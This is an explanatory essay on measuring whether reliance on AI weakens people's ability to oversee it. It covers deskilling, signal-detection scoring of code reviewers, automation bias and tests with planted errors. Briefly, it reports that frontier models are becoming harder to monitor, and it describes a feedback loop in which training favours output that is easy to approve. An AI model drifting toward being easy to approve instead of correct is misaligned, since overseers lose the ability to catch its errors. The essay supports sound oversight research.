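# Measuring whether reliance on AI weakens people's ability to oversee it

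## Why overseeing AI depends on human skill

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks what an AI system produces and corrects or stops it when it goes wrong. For example, a software engineer who used to write code may now mostly review code written by an AI model and decide whether it goes into the product. Suppose the model makes a website faster by storing each user's access rights for an hour instead of looking them up at every click. The change passes all the automated tests, which finish within a minute, but it lets a dismissed employee keep reading the company's files for up to an hour. To catch this, the engineer has to know that access rights can change while the program still holds an old copy, and has to think of it unprompted. The engineer must also let sound changes through, since rejecting everything is as useless as approving everything. Oversight capacity is the ability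 to detect a specified kind of error in AI output, and to tell it from sound work, without help from the AI under review or an equivalent one.

Engineers at the leading AI companies already work this way. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, as reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). The prospectus doesn't define "contribution", so the figure could count lines, edits or whole sets of changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts Claude's share of the code that went into the company's codebase in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026. One employee quoted there last wrote code about five months earlier. Another describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand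 why". Two remarks are not a measurement, but the second roughly describes how it would feel to lose the ability to oversee AI.

European law relies on people in this position. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to spot anomalies, interpret and override the output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how those people should keep their competence once AI does the routine work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out this gap.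 An ordinary coding assistant usually falls outside the high-risk class, so the engineer's employer may not have even these duties.

### The argument

The worry about this arrangement has a simple form:

1. Overseeing AI takes skill.
2. People keep a skill only by practising it.
3. AI takes over the work that gave them the practice.
4. Nothing else takes that work's place.
5. So reliance on AI weakens people's ability to oversee it.

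The original version of this argument is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by for emergencies. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long time watching the computer, the experienced operator may have become a novice, but will have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge also noticed that the first automated plants relied on former manual operators as monitors, who had skills that later operators would have no chance to acquire. The problem therefore has two forms, deskilling (losing a skill) and never-skilling (failing to acquire it).

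*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves, including editing files and running programs. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because an agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them and keeps asking for permission to continue, so users start approving without looking. It also describes a possible feedback loop that the machines of 1983 could not create. Developers train models partly on users' approvals, so if tired overseers approve whatever reads fluently, training will favour output that is easy to approve, and the next model will be harder to oversee. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

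### Testing the premises

Some errors take no skill to find. Anyone can see that a program has crashed, and automated checks find things that people overlook. When Anthropic reviewed its past code, it concluded that an automated reviewer, itself a version of Claude, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai service. To catch the other two thirds or so, somebody has to know what correct behaviour looks like. Similarly, Bainbridge observed that when temperatures or pressures in an industrial process must follow a set course over time, a monitor who does not know that course cannot see a departure from it.

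Skill also stops helping when errors are too hard for anyone to catch. Companies often automate a decision because the machine makes it better than people do. Bainbridge concluded that a human who must then judge whether the machine decided well "has been given an impossible task". If no engineer could find a certain flaw however much code they wrote, lack of practice does not explain why it goes unnoticed. Oversight therefore depends on skill only for errors that a practised person would catch and an unpractised one would miss. The size of this middle range differs from task to task and changes as models improve.

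Skill is also not enough for oversight. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Gan and Gan describe three people who approve a faulty change and leave the same record of approval: a skilled person who has lost track of what is going on, someone who goes along with whatever the tool recommends, and someone who is no longer good enough at the job. Better displays might help the first and a different routine might help the second, but neither would restore the knowledge and skill that the third has lost.

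There is good general evidence that skills fade without practice. Gan and Gan cite 1998 work by Arthur and colleagues, who found that unused skills decay, and decay faster for cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than for physical ones. They also cite a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann, who found that recent flying was a better predictor of how well a pilot flew a precision approach by hand than total flying experience. This is a correlation, and pilots who fly well by hand may simply choose to do it more often. Regulators also assume that skills fade, and require recent practice. An American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. This evidence doesn't show how fast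 a code reviewer's skills decay, but it makes it hard to argue that they don't.

It is harder to say which kind of practice counts. The engineer who has stopped writing code still reads it, and reviewing is also practice. By Anthropic's figures, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Montoro reports a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter. Some of these engineers may have looked over more code in a year than their predecessors did in a career. If catching errors is a separate skill that people learn by looking for errors, AI could be giving these engineers more of the relevant practice than they ever had.

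Whether reviewing AI output builds the skill needed to oversee it depends partly on time and more on feedback. An engineer who handles eight times as much code in the same working day has at most an eighth as much time for each line. Bainbridge argued that knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through using it and finding out whether one was right. A programmer who writes a faulty line usually finds out within minutes, when the program fails, but a reviewer who approves one may not find out for months, if ever. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and drafts none. The lawyer's feedback may take even longer, because a missing clause may come to light only in a dispute years later.

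As the AI improves, people get less of this kind of practice. Bainbridge acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience, and concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. Anthropic reports that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude mid-task has fallen steadily for a year. That is good news about Claude, but it also means that Anthropic's engineers see fewer failures and have fewer chances to learn what failure looks like.

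The premise that nothing replaces the lost work is the weakest of the four, because organisations could choose to replace it. Bainbridge suggested having operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, giving them a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their underlying task without AI, and that employers plant known errors in agent output to see whether reviewers catch them. Gan and Gan note that medical trainees have learned certain skills better by practising them deliberately in simulations than through conventional training in clinics. But nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so for such faults Bainbridge could recommend only training in general strategies.

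Organisations may not pay for the practice that would keep their reviewers skilled. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers and decides how much practice to fund. While the checker works, a better checker makes additional human skill less valuable, so the organisation funds less practice. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker funds no routine practice. It detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for the organisation with the worst checker. When the checker first fails, however, reviewers at the first organisation detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the second. The managers in the model foresee this loss and accept it because practice costs money. Gan and Gan chose the values that produce these percentages, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but do not measure its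 size in any real firm.

Retraining people once trouble starts does not solve this. If a team loses a tenth of its capability in each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, its capability shrinks three times before the training helps. To stay at or above a required level of 1 throughout, the team has to begin with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. It needs this reserve in advance, and someone has to check that the reserve exists. Aviation shows that the means to check can be lacking. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. Three years later, as Gan and Gan recount, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

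### The calculator precedent

Research on pocket calculators counts against a general law that people lose whatever skill they hand to a machine. Two meta-analyses pooled the results of earlier studies on calculators in the classroom. Hembree and Dessart (1986) covered 79 studies, and Ellington (2003) covered 54. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that both found calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. The World Economic Forum article states in passing that the calculator "took a generation to dull mental arithmetic", but it names no study to support this.

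Those who think generative AI will turn out differently reply that it can take over the reasoning itself, including the choice of approach. A calculator does the sums but leaves the student to decide which sums to do and what the answer means. Margondai and colleagues describe this argument as a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support. Mitchell and colleagues draw a similar distinction in response to the objection that people will adjust to AI agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise.

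The reply is plausible, and the calculator studies also differ from the engineer's case in two ways. They took place in schools, where teachers set and correct exercises, which replaced the lost practice or prevented the loss. An employer would have to arrange this deliberately. Calculators also hardly ever get a sum wrong, so their users seldom need to catch mistakes. The studies seriously weaken the inference that a person loses a skill because a machine does the work, but they don't show what happens to a working adult whose job is to find a machine's mistakes and who gets no lessons.

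### Finding out whether AI is the cause

The argument leads to a prediction about cause and effect, and its premises are uncertain enough that only measurement can settle how far it holds. Researchers who try to measure such effects use a few statistical ideas, which the engineer's case can illustrate with invented numbers.

The effect of AI on a person's skill is the gap between her actual test score and her counterfactual score, the one she would have had without AI. Suppose an engineer found 15 of 20 planted errors in 2024 and, after two years of reviewing AI-written code, finds 14 of 20 in an equally hard test in 2026. Her score fell by one, but the effect of AI could be larger or smaller. If writing code herself for those two years would have brought her to 17, AI lowered her score by three. AI had no effect if she would have slipped to 14 anyway because she moved to an unfamiliar product.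 Nobody can observe the counterfactual score, so every study has to use a stand-in for it, such as other people or the same person at another time, and the stand-in may be a poor one.

A stand-in usually fails because of a confound, something other than AI use that could produce the same difference in scores. For example, a team of ten reviewers might have five seniors who each catch 17 errors and five juniors who each catch 13, for an average of 15. If the company brings in an AI tool and, in the same year, four more juniors replace four of the seniors, the team's average drops to 13.4 although no one on it has lost any skill. Margondai and colleagues report that critics of a much-discussed colonoscopy study raised a similar objection, that the patients doctors examined before AI arrived differed from those they examined afterward in ways that affect detection.

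A randomised trial deals with confounds by assigning access to AI at random. Researchers might recruit 200 engineers, randomly assign 100 to work with an AI assistant for six months and 100 to work without one, and then give everyone the same test without the assistant. The two groups should start out alike on average in experience, motivation and everything else, including things nobody thought to record, so the group without AI shows roughly how the other group would have performed had it not used AI. Chance can still produce uneven groups, especially small ones, and people in the group without AI may secretly use it. A six-month trial is also weak evidence about the effects of ten years of use.

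Trials use different tests, so researchers often express their results as an effect size in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If engineers without AI catch 14 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and engineers who had AI catch 12.5, the effect is (12.5 − 14) / 3, or −0.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the AI group scores below about 69% of the other group. The effect size also depends on how much scores vary within a group. Among engineers of very similar ability, with a standard deviation of only 1.5, the same loss of 1.5 errors would be an effect of −1.0, twice as large even though the engineers missed no more errors.

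## How to score a person's ability to catch AI errors

The hypothetical test scores above counted only the errors an engineer found. Someone who flagged every change would get full marks, and the count means little unless the tester says which errors the test contains.

### One kind of error at a time

To score oversight capacity, a tester has to name the class of error the reviewer should catch. For the engineer, the class might be stale permissions, meaning code that keeps using a stored copy of a user's access rights after an administrator has withdrawn them. The engineer may be good at spotting these and bad at spotting rounding mistakes in invoices, so an average of the two scores wouldn't describe either ability. The tester also has to set what the reviewer can see, how long the review may take and what counts as a catch.

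The IQ scores, job titles and training records that employers already hold are poor measures of this ability. An IQ test measures reasoning on problems that need little special knowledge, but spotting a stale permission depends on knowing how one kind of software goes wrong. An engineer could forget how that software fails and still have the same IQ. Job titles mostly reflect what people did in the past. Training records track attendance, and Gan and Gan point out that neither course hours nor mandatory clicks on an approval button show that anyone has learned anything.

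Accuracy with the AI checker switched on measures the person and the checker together, so it doesn't show how well the person can catch errors alone, even though it comes from real work. If the checker finds 80% of errors by itself, a reviewer who copies its verdicts also scores 80%, and would keep that score even after forgetting everything about access rights.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying overseers with signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence. The reviewer sees a mixture of faulty and sound cases and flags or passes each one. Two rates summarise the results. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that the reviewer flags (the rest are misses), and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the reviewer flags.

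The theory assumes that each case arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the reviewer flags it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty cases arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, because some sound code looks odd and some faulty code looks ordinary. A reviewer can catch more errors just by lowering the threshold, at the price of more false alarms. A reviewer who becomes more skilled sees a bigger difference between the groups, so their averages move apart. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, then

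d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Since 80% of the curve lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above its average, z(0.80) is 0.84. Similarly, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.20) is −0.84. If a reviewer flags 80% of faulty cases and 20% of sound ones, the threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above the average of the sound cases, since only 20% of those pass it, and 0.84 below the average of the faulty cases, since 80% of those pass it. The two averages are therefore 1.68 standard deviations apart, so the reviewer's d′ is 1.68. Someone who flags faulty and sound cases equally often has a d′ of 0. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes a d′ of 5 as near perfect.

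Now suppose the same reviewer takes an equally hard test two years later and flags 70% of the faulty cases and 12% of the sound ones. Since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.12) is −1.17, d′ is about 1.70, practically the same as before. The reviewer tells faulty from sound work as well as before but has become more lenient, and so misses ten more errors per 100 faulty cases. An employer who looks only at the hit rate will mistake this for a loss of skill. If the hit rate had dropped to 70% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%, d′ would have fallen to 1.37, a real loss of sensitivity.

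The criterion c measures the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines it as −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag errors. In the example, c rises from 0 to 0.33. The employer should care about this rise too, because the reviewer misses more errors. Asking the reviewer to be stricter may fix it, while a fall in d′ calls for practice or training.

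Leniency may even be the right response to better AI. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard rule for the best threshold. A reviewer should flag a case when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty case as from a sound one, where

β = (share of sound cases ÷ share of faulty cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

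If half the cases are faulty and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, the optimal β is 1. If only one case in ten is faulty, the optimal β rises to 9, so a sensible reviewer passes many cases they would have flagged when half were faulty. It returns to 1 if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, which may well be true of a security hole.

The share of faulty cases in a test changes how people behave. *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake identity documents, varied how common the fakes were. This shifted people's criterion but had no detectable effect on their d′. A hit rate from a test in which half the cases are faulty may therefore be a poor guide to work in which errors are rare, and d′ is likely to be a better one.

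Separating the two measures can also show whether training made people better at spotting AI output or only more inclined to answer "AI". *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a course that taught analysts to recognise AI-generated pictures. The training session used 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so it might have taught the analysts only to answer "AI" more often. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while the criterion shifted towards answering "AI" by 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement was therefore in telling the two kinds of image apart.

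### Running the test

Gan and Gan describe how to apply these measures to people who normally work with an automated checker. The cases must be new to the reviewers, and independent judges must already have decided which ones are faulty. For some errors, someone must first choose a standard. For example, Langer and colleagues note that nobody can score how well people detect unfair outputs without choosing a definition of fairness.

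Real errors of a single class are often too rare to fill a test, so the tester can seed them by planting known errors in work that someone has already verified. Reactor operators face simulated faults when they requalify, and software engineers have planted bugs since the 1970s to find out how good their tests are. The test cases should resemble the situations in which people will have to catch errors without help. If the checker is likely to fail because the software has changed, the reviewers will be facing unfamiliar code, and a test on familiar code would overstate their ability.

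*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports a test of error checks on scientific code, using 65 planted defects, such as a flipped sign or a confusion of degrees with radians, and 69 control changes without a planted defect. The full set of checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects. One check was a review by an AI model, which rejected 46 defective changes but gave the planted defect as its reason in only 44. Someone who flags a faulty change because of a badly named variable has not caught the fault, so a tester should ask for reasons. The same rule has to apply to sound cases, so a rejection should count as a false alarm only if the reviewer reported an error of the named class.

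The models also rejected many of the control changes, and most of their objections pointed to real weaknesses in the code or its tests. If a supposedly sound case has an unnoticed flaw, a reviewer who catches it is scored as raising a false alarm, which lowers the scores of the most careful reviewers. The developers chose the reviewing model that caught the most defects, but it also made the most false rejections, so its catches alone don't show whether it was better at telling good code from bad or just stricter.

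Each reviewer takes the test once with the usual checker and once without it. The tester needs two sets of cases so that nobody sees the same case twice. Half the reviewers get set A with the checker and set B without it, and the other half get the reverse, so that any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out. The checker then judges all the cases alone. Repeating this checker-only test on fresh cases from current work can reveal a silent failure, in which the checker still runs but no longer recognises errors because the work has changed.

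Even after one checker is removed, a reviewer may still rely on something the checker relied on. Gan and Gan give the example of a reviewer and a second AI model that both consult the same incorrect reference material. Both would make the same mistake, so their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

### Separating the person from the checker

Subtracting the reviewer's unaided hit rate from the aided one is a poor measure of the checker's contribution, because the checker and the reviewer catch many of the same errors. Under certain conditions, however, the squares of their separate d′ values add up to the square of the aided reviewer's d′.

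If two independent sources of evidence each have a d′ of 1, adding their evidence doubles the distance between the averages for faulty and sound cases, from 1 to 2. The spread grows only by a factor of √2, because independent errors partly cancel. The combined d′ is therefore 2/√2, or about 1.41, and its square is 2, the sum of the two original squares. The squares also add when one source is better, as long as that source gets proportionately more weight.

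Gan and Gan apply this to an organisation in their model whose reviewers detect 50.0% of errors without the checker and 91.1% with it, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.645, d′ is 1.645 without the checker and 2.993 with it. The squares are 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker contributes the difference, 6.25. Of the remaining 2.71, 0.25 is the model's baseline for people without the relevant training, who would still catch some errors from elementary tests and other evidence open to anyone. The other 2.46 is the reviewers' skill.

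| Who or what does the checking | d′ | d′² | Errors detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the relevant training | 0.50 | 0.25 | 12.6% |
| Reviewers without the checker | 1.645 | 2.71 | 50.0% |
| Checker alone | 2.50 | 6.25 | 80.4% |
| Reviewers with the checker | 2.993 | 8.96 | 91.1% |

We can also use these units to measure how far the reviewers are from a given standard. To detect 90% of errors unaided at the same false-alarm rate, they would need a d′ of 2.926. Squaring that and subtracting the baseline gives 8.31, about 3.4 times their current skill. The required skill rises proportionally more than the detection rate, which goes from 50% to 90%, because the errors they still miss are the hardest to tell from sound work.

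In this example, the checker adds exactly as much as its own score implies it could. Real reviewers will often gain less from it, and part of the shortfall may come from the checker itself. The squares add up only if the checker reports how suspicious each case is, but many checkers report only a pass or a fail, which discards information. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that a person and a pass/fail aid with a d′ of 1 each can reach a combined d′ of at most about 1.3, not 1.41. They also found a good approximation for other values, which subtracts 0.3 times the product of the two d′ values from the sum of their squares. A pass/fail version of the checker could therefore contribute about 5.0 for the reviewers in the table, even if they used it perfectly.

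People do not use such aids perfectly. In Bartlett and McCarley's first experiment, volunteers at an Australian university judged whether images made of random dots contained more orange or more blue. On some trials they saw the verdict of an automated aid with a d′ of 3, along with a number showing how strong its evidence was. The aid raised their hit rate from 82% to 90% and lowered their false-alarm rate from 14% to 10%, but their d′ was about 1 below that of an ideal combination of their judgments and the aid's. They would have done better by copying the aid, which was right 93% of the time. Judging by the average rates, the aid added roughly 2.6 to their d′² when it could have added 9.

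The volunteers in that experiment gave the aid too little weight. They moved their thresholds towards its verdicts, but by less than the best strategy required. A second group, who saw the verdicts without the numbers, did about as well, so the first group had apparently made little use of the numbers. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found similarly inefficient use of an aid when people compared faces. A shortfall in the checker's contribution is therefore a warning sign, but it can mean that people trust the checker too much, that they trust it too little, or that they and the checker use the same clues. A contribution larger than the checker's own score would suggest that the two work better in combination than as separate sources of evidence.

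### Three failures that look alike

Gan and Gan distinguish three kinds of reviewer: one who has lost the skill, one who defers to the checker, and one who has lost track of what the AI agent was doing. Any of the three could approve a change that contains a stale permission, and the record of approval would be the same, so each needs a different test.

Measuring lost skill requires comparing the engineer's unaided d′ now with her unaided d′ earlier, on equally hard cases that include all the information she needs. A low score today shows that she can't do the job alone, but she may never have been able to. The comparison has to use d′ rather than hits because hits also depend on how readily she flags errors, as the lenient reviewer illustrates.

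To measure automation bias, the tester uses cases where the checker is wrong and compares the engineer's decisions when she can see its verdict with her decisions on similar cases when she can't. If she catches the errors without the verdict but misses them after a reassuring one, she has the skill but isn't using it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

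The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions sharply lowered radiologists' accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, so seniority was not proof of good oversight in this group.

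However, the gap in accuracy between people given right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm of the wrong ones, because a right suggestion can raise people's accuracy above what they would achieve alone. Unaided performance is the better baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included this baseline, and incorrect AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below it. Neither result shows how often such mistakes happen in ordinary clinics, where an AI tool may be wrong much less often than in an experiment.

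The engineer who has lost track of the agent's work has what researchers call an out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, attributes out-of-the-loop accidents to a loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Poor displays, fading vigilance and the passivity of monitoring all contribute to this loss. Endsley treats the loss of skill as a separate problem, and expects situation awareness to suffer more as automation becomes more reliable and takes on longer sequences of tasks.

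An ordinary unaided test can miss this problem because it gives the engineer a self-contained case and lets her start fresh. To detect it, the tester has to interrupt an agent partway through a long job and ask the engineer to take over, then compare her performance with how she does on a similar job that she has followed from the start or had time to read up on. If catching up restores her d′, she had not lost the skill. Gan and Gan leave situation awareness out of their model, so their protocol would need this extra condition. Asking engineers to rate their own situation awareness is no substitute. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which such ratings correlated very poorly with objective measures.

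The failures can also occur together. An engineer who is losing her skill has good reason to rely more on the checker, and relying on it gives her less reason to follow the details. An employer that runs only one of the comparisons may find one problem and choose a remedy that leaves a larger one in place.

### Where the score can mislead

Planted errors test only whether people can catch the types of error that someone thought to plant, and the errors AI models make may change as the models do. Planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones if they look out of place in the surrounding code. Using mistakes that AI models have actually made, as the astrophysics developers did for 11 of their 65 errors, reduces this risk.

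Chance can shift a person's score considerably. According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases leaves a standard error of about 0.25 on the d′ of 1.645 in their example, so the 95% range runs from about 1.2 to 2.1. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that range corresponds to detecting between about a third and two thirds of the errors. Using 400 sound cases lowers the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases when the false-alarm rate is this low. Comparing two tests adds the uncertainty of both. If the d′ of the reviewer in the worked example had really fallen from 1.68 to 1.37, the change would have been too small to distinguish from chance using two tests of 100 faulty and 100 sound cases. A study can reduce this uncertainty by averaging over many reviewers, but an employer assessing one engineer needs a very long test.

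The formula for d′ also assumes that suspicion varies equally among faulty and sound cases. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* warns that this often fails when people have to say whether something is present, because the cases that contain it vary more. That is plausible for code, where some errors are glaring and others almost invisible. A mere change of threshold then alters d′. The usual replacement is

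dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

where s is the spread of suspicion among sound cases divided by the spread among faulty ones. If s is 0.8, the reviewer who went from 80% hits and 20% false alarms to 70% and 12% drops from 1.67 to 1.62, so there was a slight loss of sensitivity after all. The distortion grows with the change in threshold. Had the false-alarm rate fallen from 20% to 5% with d′ unchanged, the loss would have been about 0.18.

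A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to estimate s. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes the standard solution of asking for a confidence rating with each answer. Each confidence level serves as a separate threshold with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. Plotting the z values of the hit rates against those of the false-alarm rates gives a line with slope s. If s clearly differs from 1, d′ needs to be replaced.

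Neither measure accounts for time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube et al., 2026) lists too little time, badly designed displays, and lapses of attention or motivation among the things that can stop an overseer from noticing a problem. A tester can keep the display and time limit the same across tests, but the limit also has to resemble the one at work. An engineer who used to find stale permissions in ten minutes and now needs forty will keep her old d′ on a test without a time limit, but will miss those permissions in a job that allows her ten minutes.

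## What would count as erosion

Researchers and journalists use "erosion" and "deskilling" for several changes, some of which involve no loss of ability. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, uses "deskilling" for both medicine and computer science. But the best-known medical study concerns experienced doctors who may have lost a skill, and a trial with programmers tested how well they learned something new. A person may lose a skill, never acquire it, stop trying as hard, or do worse only because a helpful tool is no longer available. People who keep their skill can also fall behind because AI output has become harder to check. An employer needs to know which of these has happened, because each calls for a different remedy.

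### Skills lost and skills never learned

Deskilling means that a person can no longer catch errors they once could. Margondai and colleagues describe a possible case from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After AI assistance became routine at several centres, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. The drop would reflect a true decline in capacity if the doctors had become worse at spotting the same adenomas. Because the patients also differed between the two periods, the drop is consistent with deskilling but doesn't establish it.

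Deskilling can weaken some of the skills a job requires and leave others intact. Margondai and colleagues cite 2014 research by Casner and colleagues, which found that airline pilots who used automation had largely kept their manual skills but had become worse at diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. Similarly, an engineer might still write correct code when asked but no longer think to check what happens when someone's access rights change. This loss would not show up in a coding exercise but could in a test with planted errors.

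An engineer who has had AI write her code since her first day risks never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) gives a small-scale example. In a randomised trial with 52 developers, those who worked with AI scored lower on comprehension, except when they used it for explanations. They learned less in the time available, but they might have learned the rest later. According to *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), there is no direct evidence yet of never-skilling in medical trainees.

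Never-skilling doesn't lower anyone's score, so comparing people with their past selves won't reveal it. Suppose engineers who trained before AI catch 17 of 20 planted errors after ten years in the job, and engineers who trained with AI catch 14 at the same point. Those who trained with AI may have improved every year, but as their older colleagues retire, the company's average drops from 17 to 14, and the workforce loses capacity without any individual getting worse. Detecting this requires comparing people at the same career stage, because juniors usually catch fewer errors than seniors and may catch up later.

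Some skills are safe to lose in this way, but only if nobody needs them as a fallback. Tsim and colleagues repeat an example from Ke and colleagues, who say that surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to operate without it and don't need to. But surgeons sometimes have to abandon a keyhole operation and continue with open surgery. An overseer's job is to be the fallback when the AI gets something wrong, so the example gives little reassurance about losing oversight skills.

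Medical educators have a third term, mis-skilling. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) uses it for cases where errors or bias in AI output reinforce the wrong behaviour. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) relates all three terms to a doctor's mental picture of how a disease usually presents. Relying on AI may stop this picture from forming (never-skilling), let it fade (deskilling) or make it inaccurate (mis-skilling).

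Mis-skilling is a particular problem for oversight because the overseer may learn to regard the AI's typical mistakes as normal. If AI-written code always stores access rights for an hour and nobody objects, a new engineer may conclude that this is standard practice. On a test, she would miss the AI's habitual errors more often than other errors that are equally hard to spot. Tsim and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues as direct evidence of mis-skilling. In the trial, medical students given misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students given no explanation. But automation bias alone could produce that result. The evidence would be stronger if students repeated the mistake later, on new cases and without AI.

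### Worse results with the same skill

People can also do worse because they try less. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials in which people who lost an AI assistant after about ten minutes gave up more often than people who had never had one. In the first experiment, those who lost the assistant skipped 20% of the test problems, compared with 11% in the control group. They also solved fewer problems, which may reflect lower ability, lower effort or both, since someone who skips a problem gets no credit even if they could have solved it.

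This ambiguity remains when a tester uses d′ instead of a simple count of hits. Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 1.68, who flags 80% of faulty cases and 20% of sound ones, now reads only half the cases and passes the rest unread. Her hit rate falls to 40% and her false-alarm rate to 10%. Her d′ drops to 1.03, as if she had lost much of her skill. To distinguish low effort from lost skill, a tester can record how long she spends on each case, require a reason for every verdict and reward correct answers. If her score recovers when effort is rewarded, she still had the ability. Low effort is still a problem for whoever depends on her reviews, and it may lead to deskilling if she goes without practice for long enough.

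People's performance can drop when a tool is removed even if their skill hasn't changed. Gan and Gan's reviewers detect 91.1% of errors with their checker and 50.0% without it. If they also detected 50.0% before they had the checker, they have lost no skill, although the company now depends on the checker and may need a plan for outages.

Part of such a drop may be temporary. Greengrass suggests that a doctor used to step-by-step prompts from an AI may keep working one step at a time after the prompts stop, instead of planning ahead. If the doctor recovers after a few days of unaided work, the AI had disrupted a habit, whereas a problem that lasts for months despite regular practice looks more like a lost skill. A single test right after the AI is removed can't distinguish between the two, but it does show how people would cope in the first hours of an outage.

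Oversight can also get worse while the overseer stays the same. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, although the monitors are often AI models and not people. Suppose an engineer catches 15 of 20 errors typical of 2024 models when tested in 2024 and again in 2026, but only 10 of 20 errors typical of 2026 models. Her ability to catch the older errors hasn't declined, and she was never better at catching the newer ones. She needs new training or better tools, and going back to her old work may not help.

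Software can become safer even as the engineer's hit rate falls. If the 2024 model made 100 errors in 1,000 changes and she caught 75%, 25 got through. If the 2026 model makes 20 errors in 1,000 changes and she catches half, only 10 get through. The errors that remain may be more serious, so neither the hit rate nor the number of missed errors is enough to tell whether the company is better off.

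### Loss compared with what?

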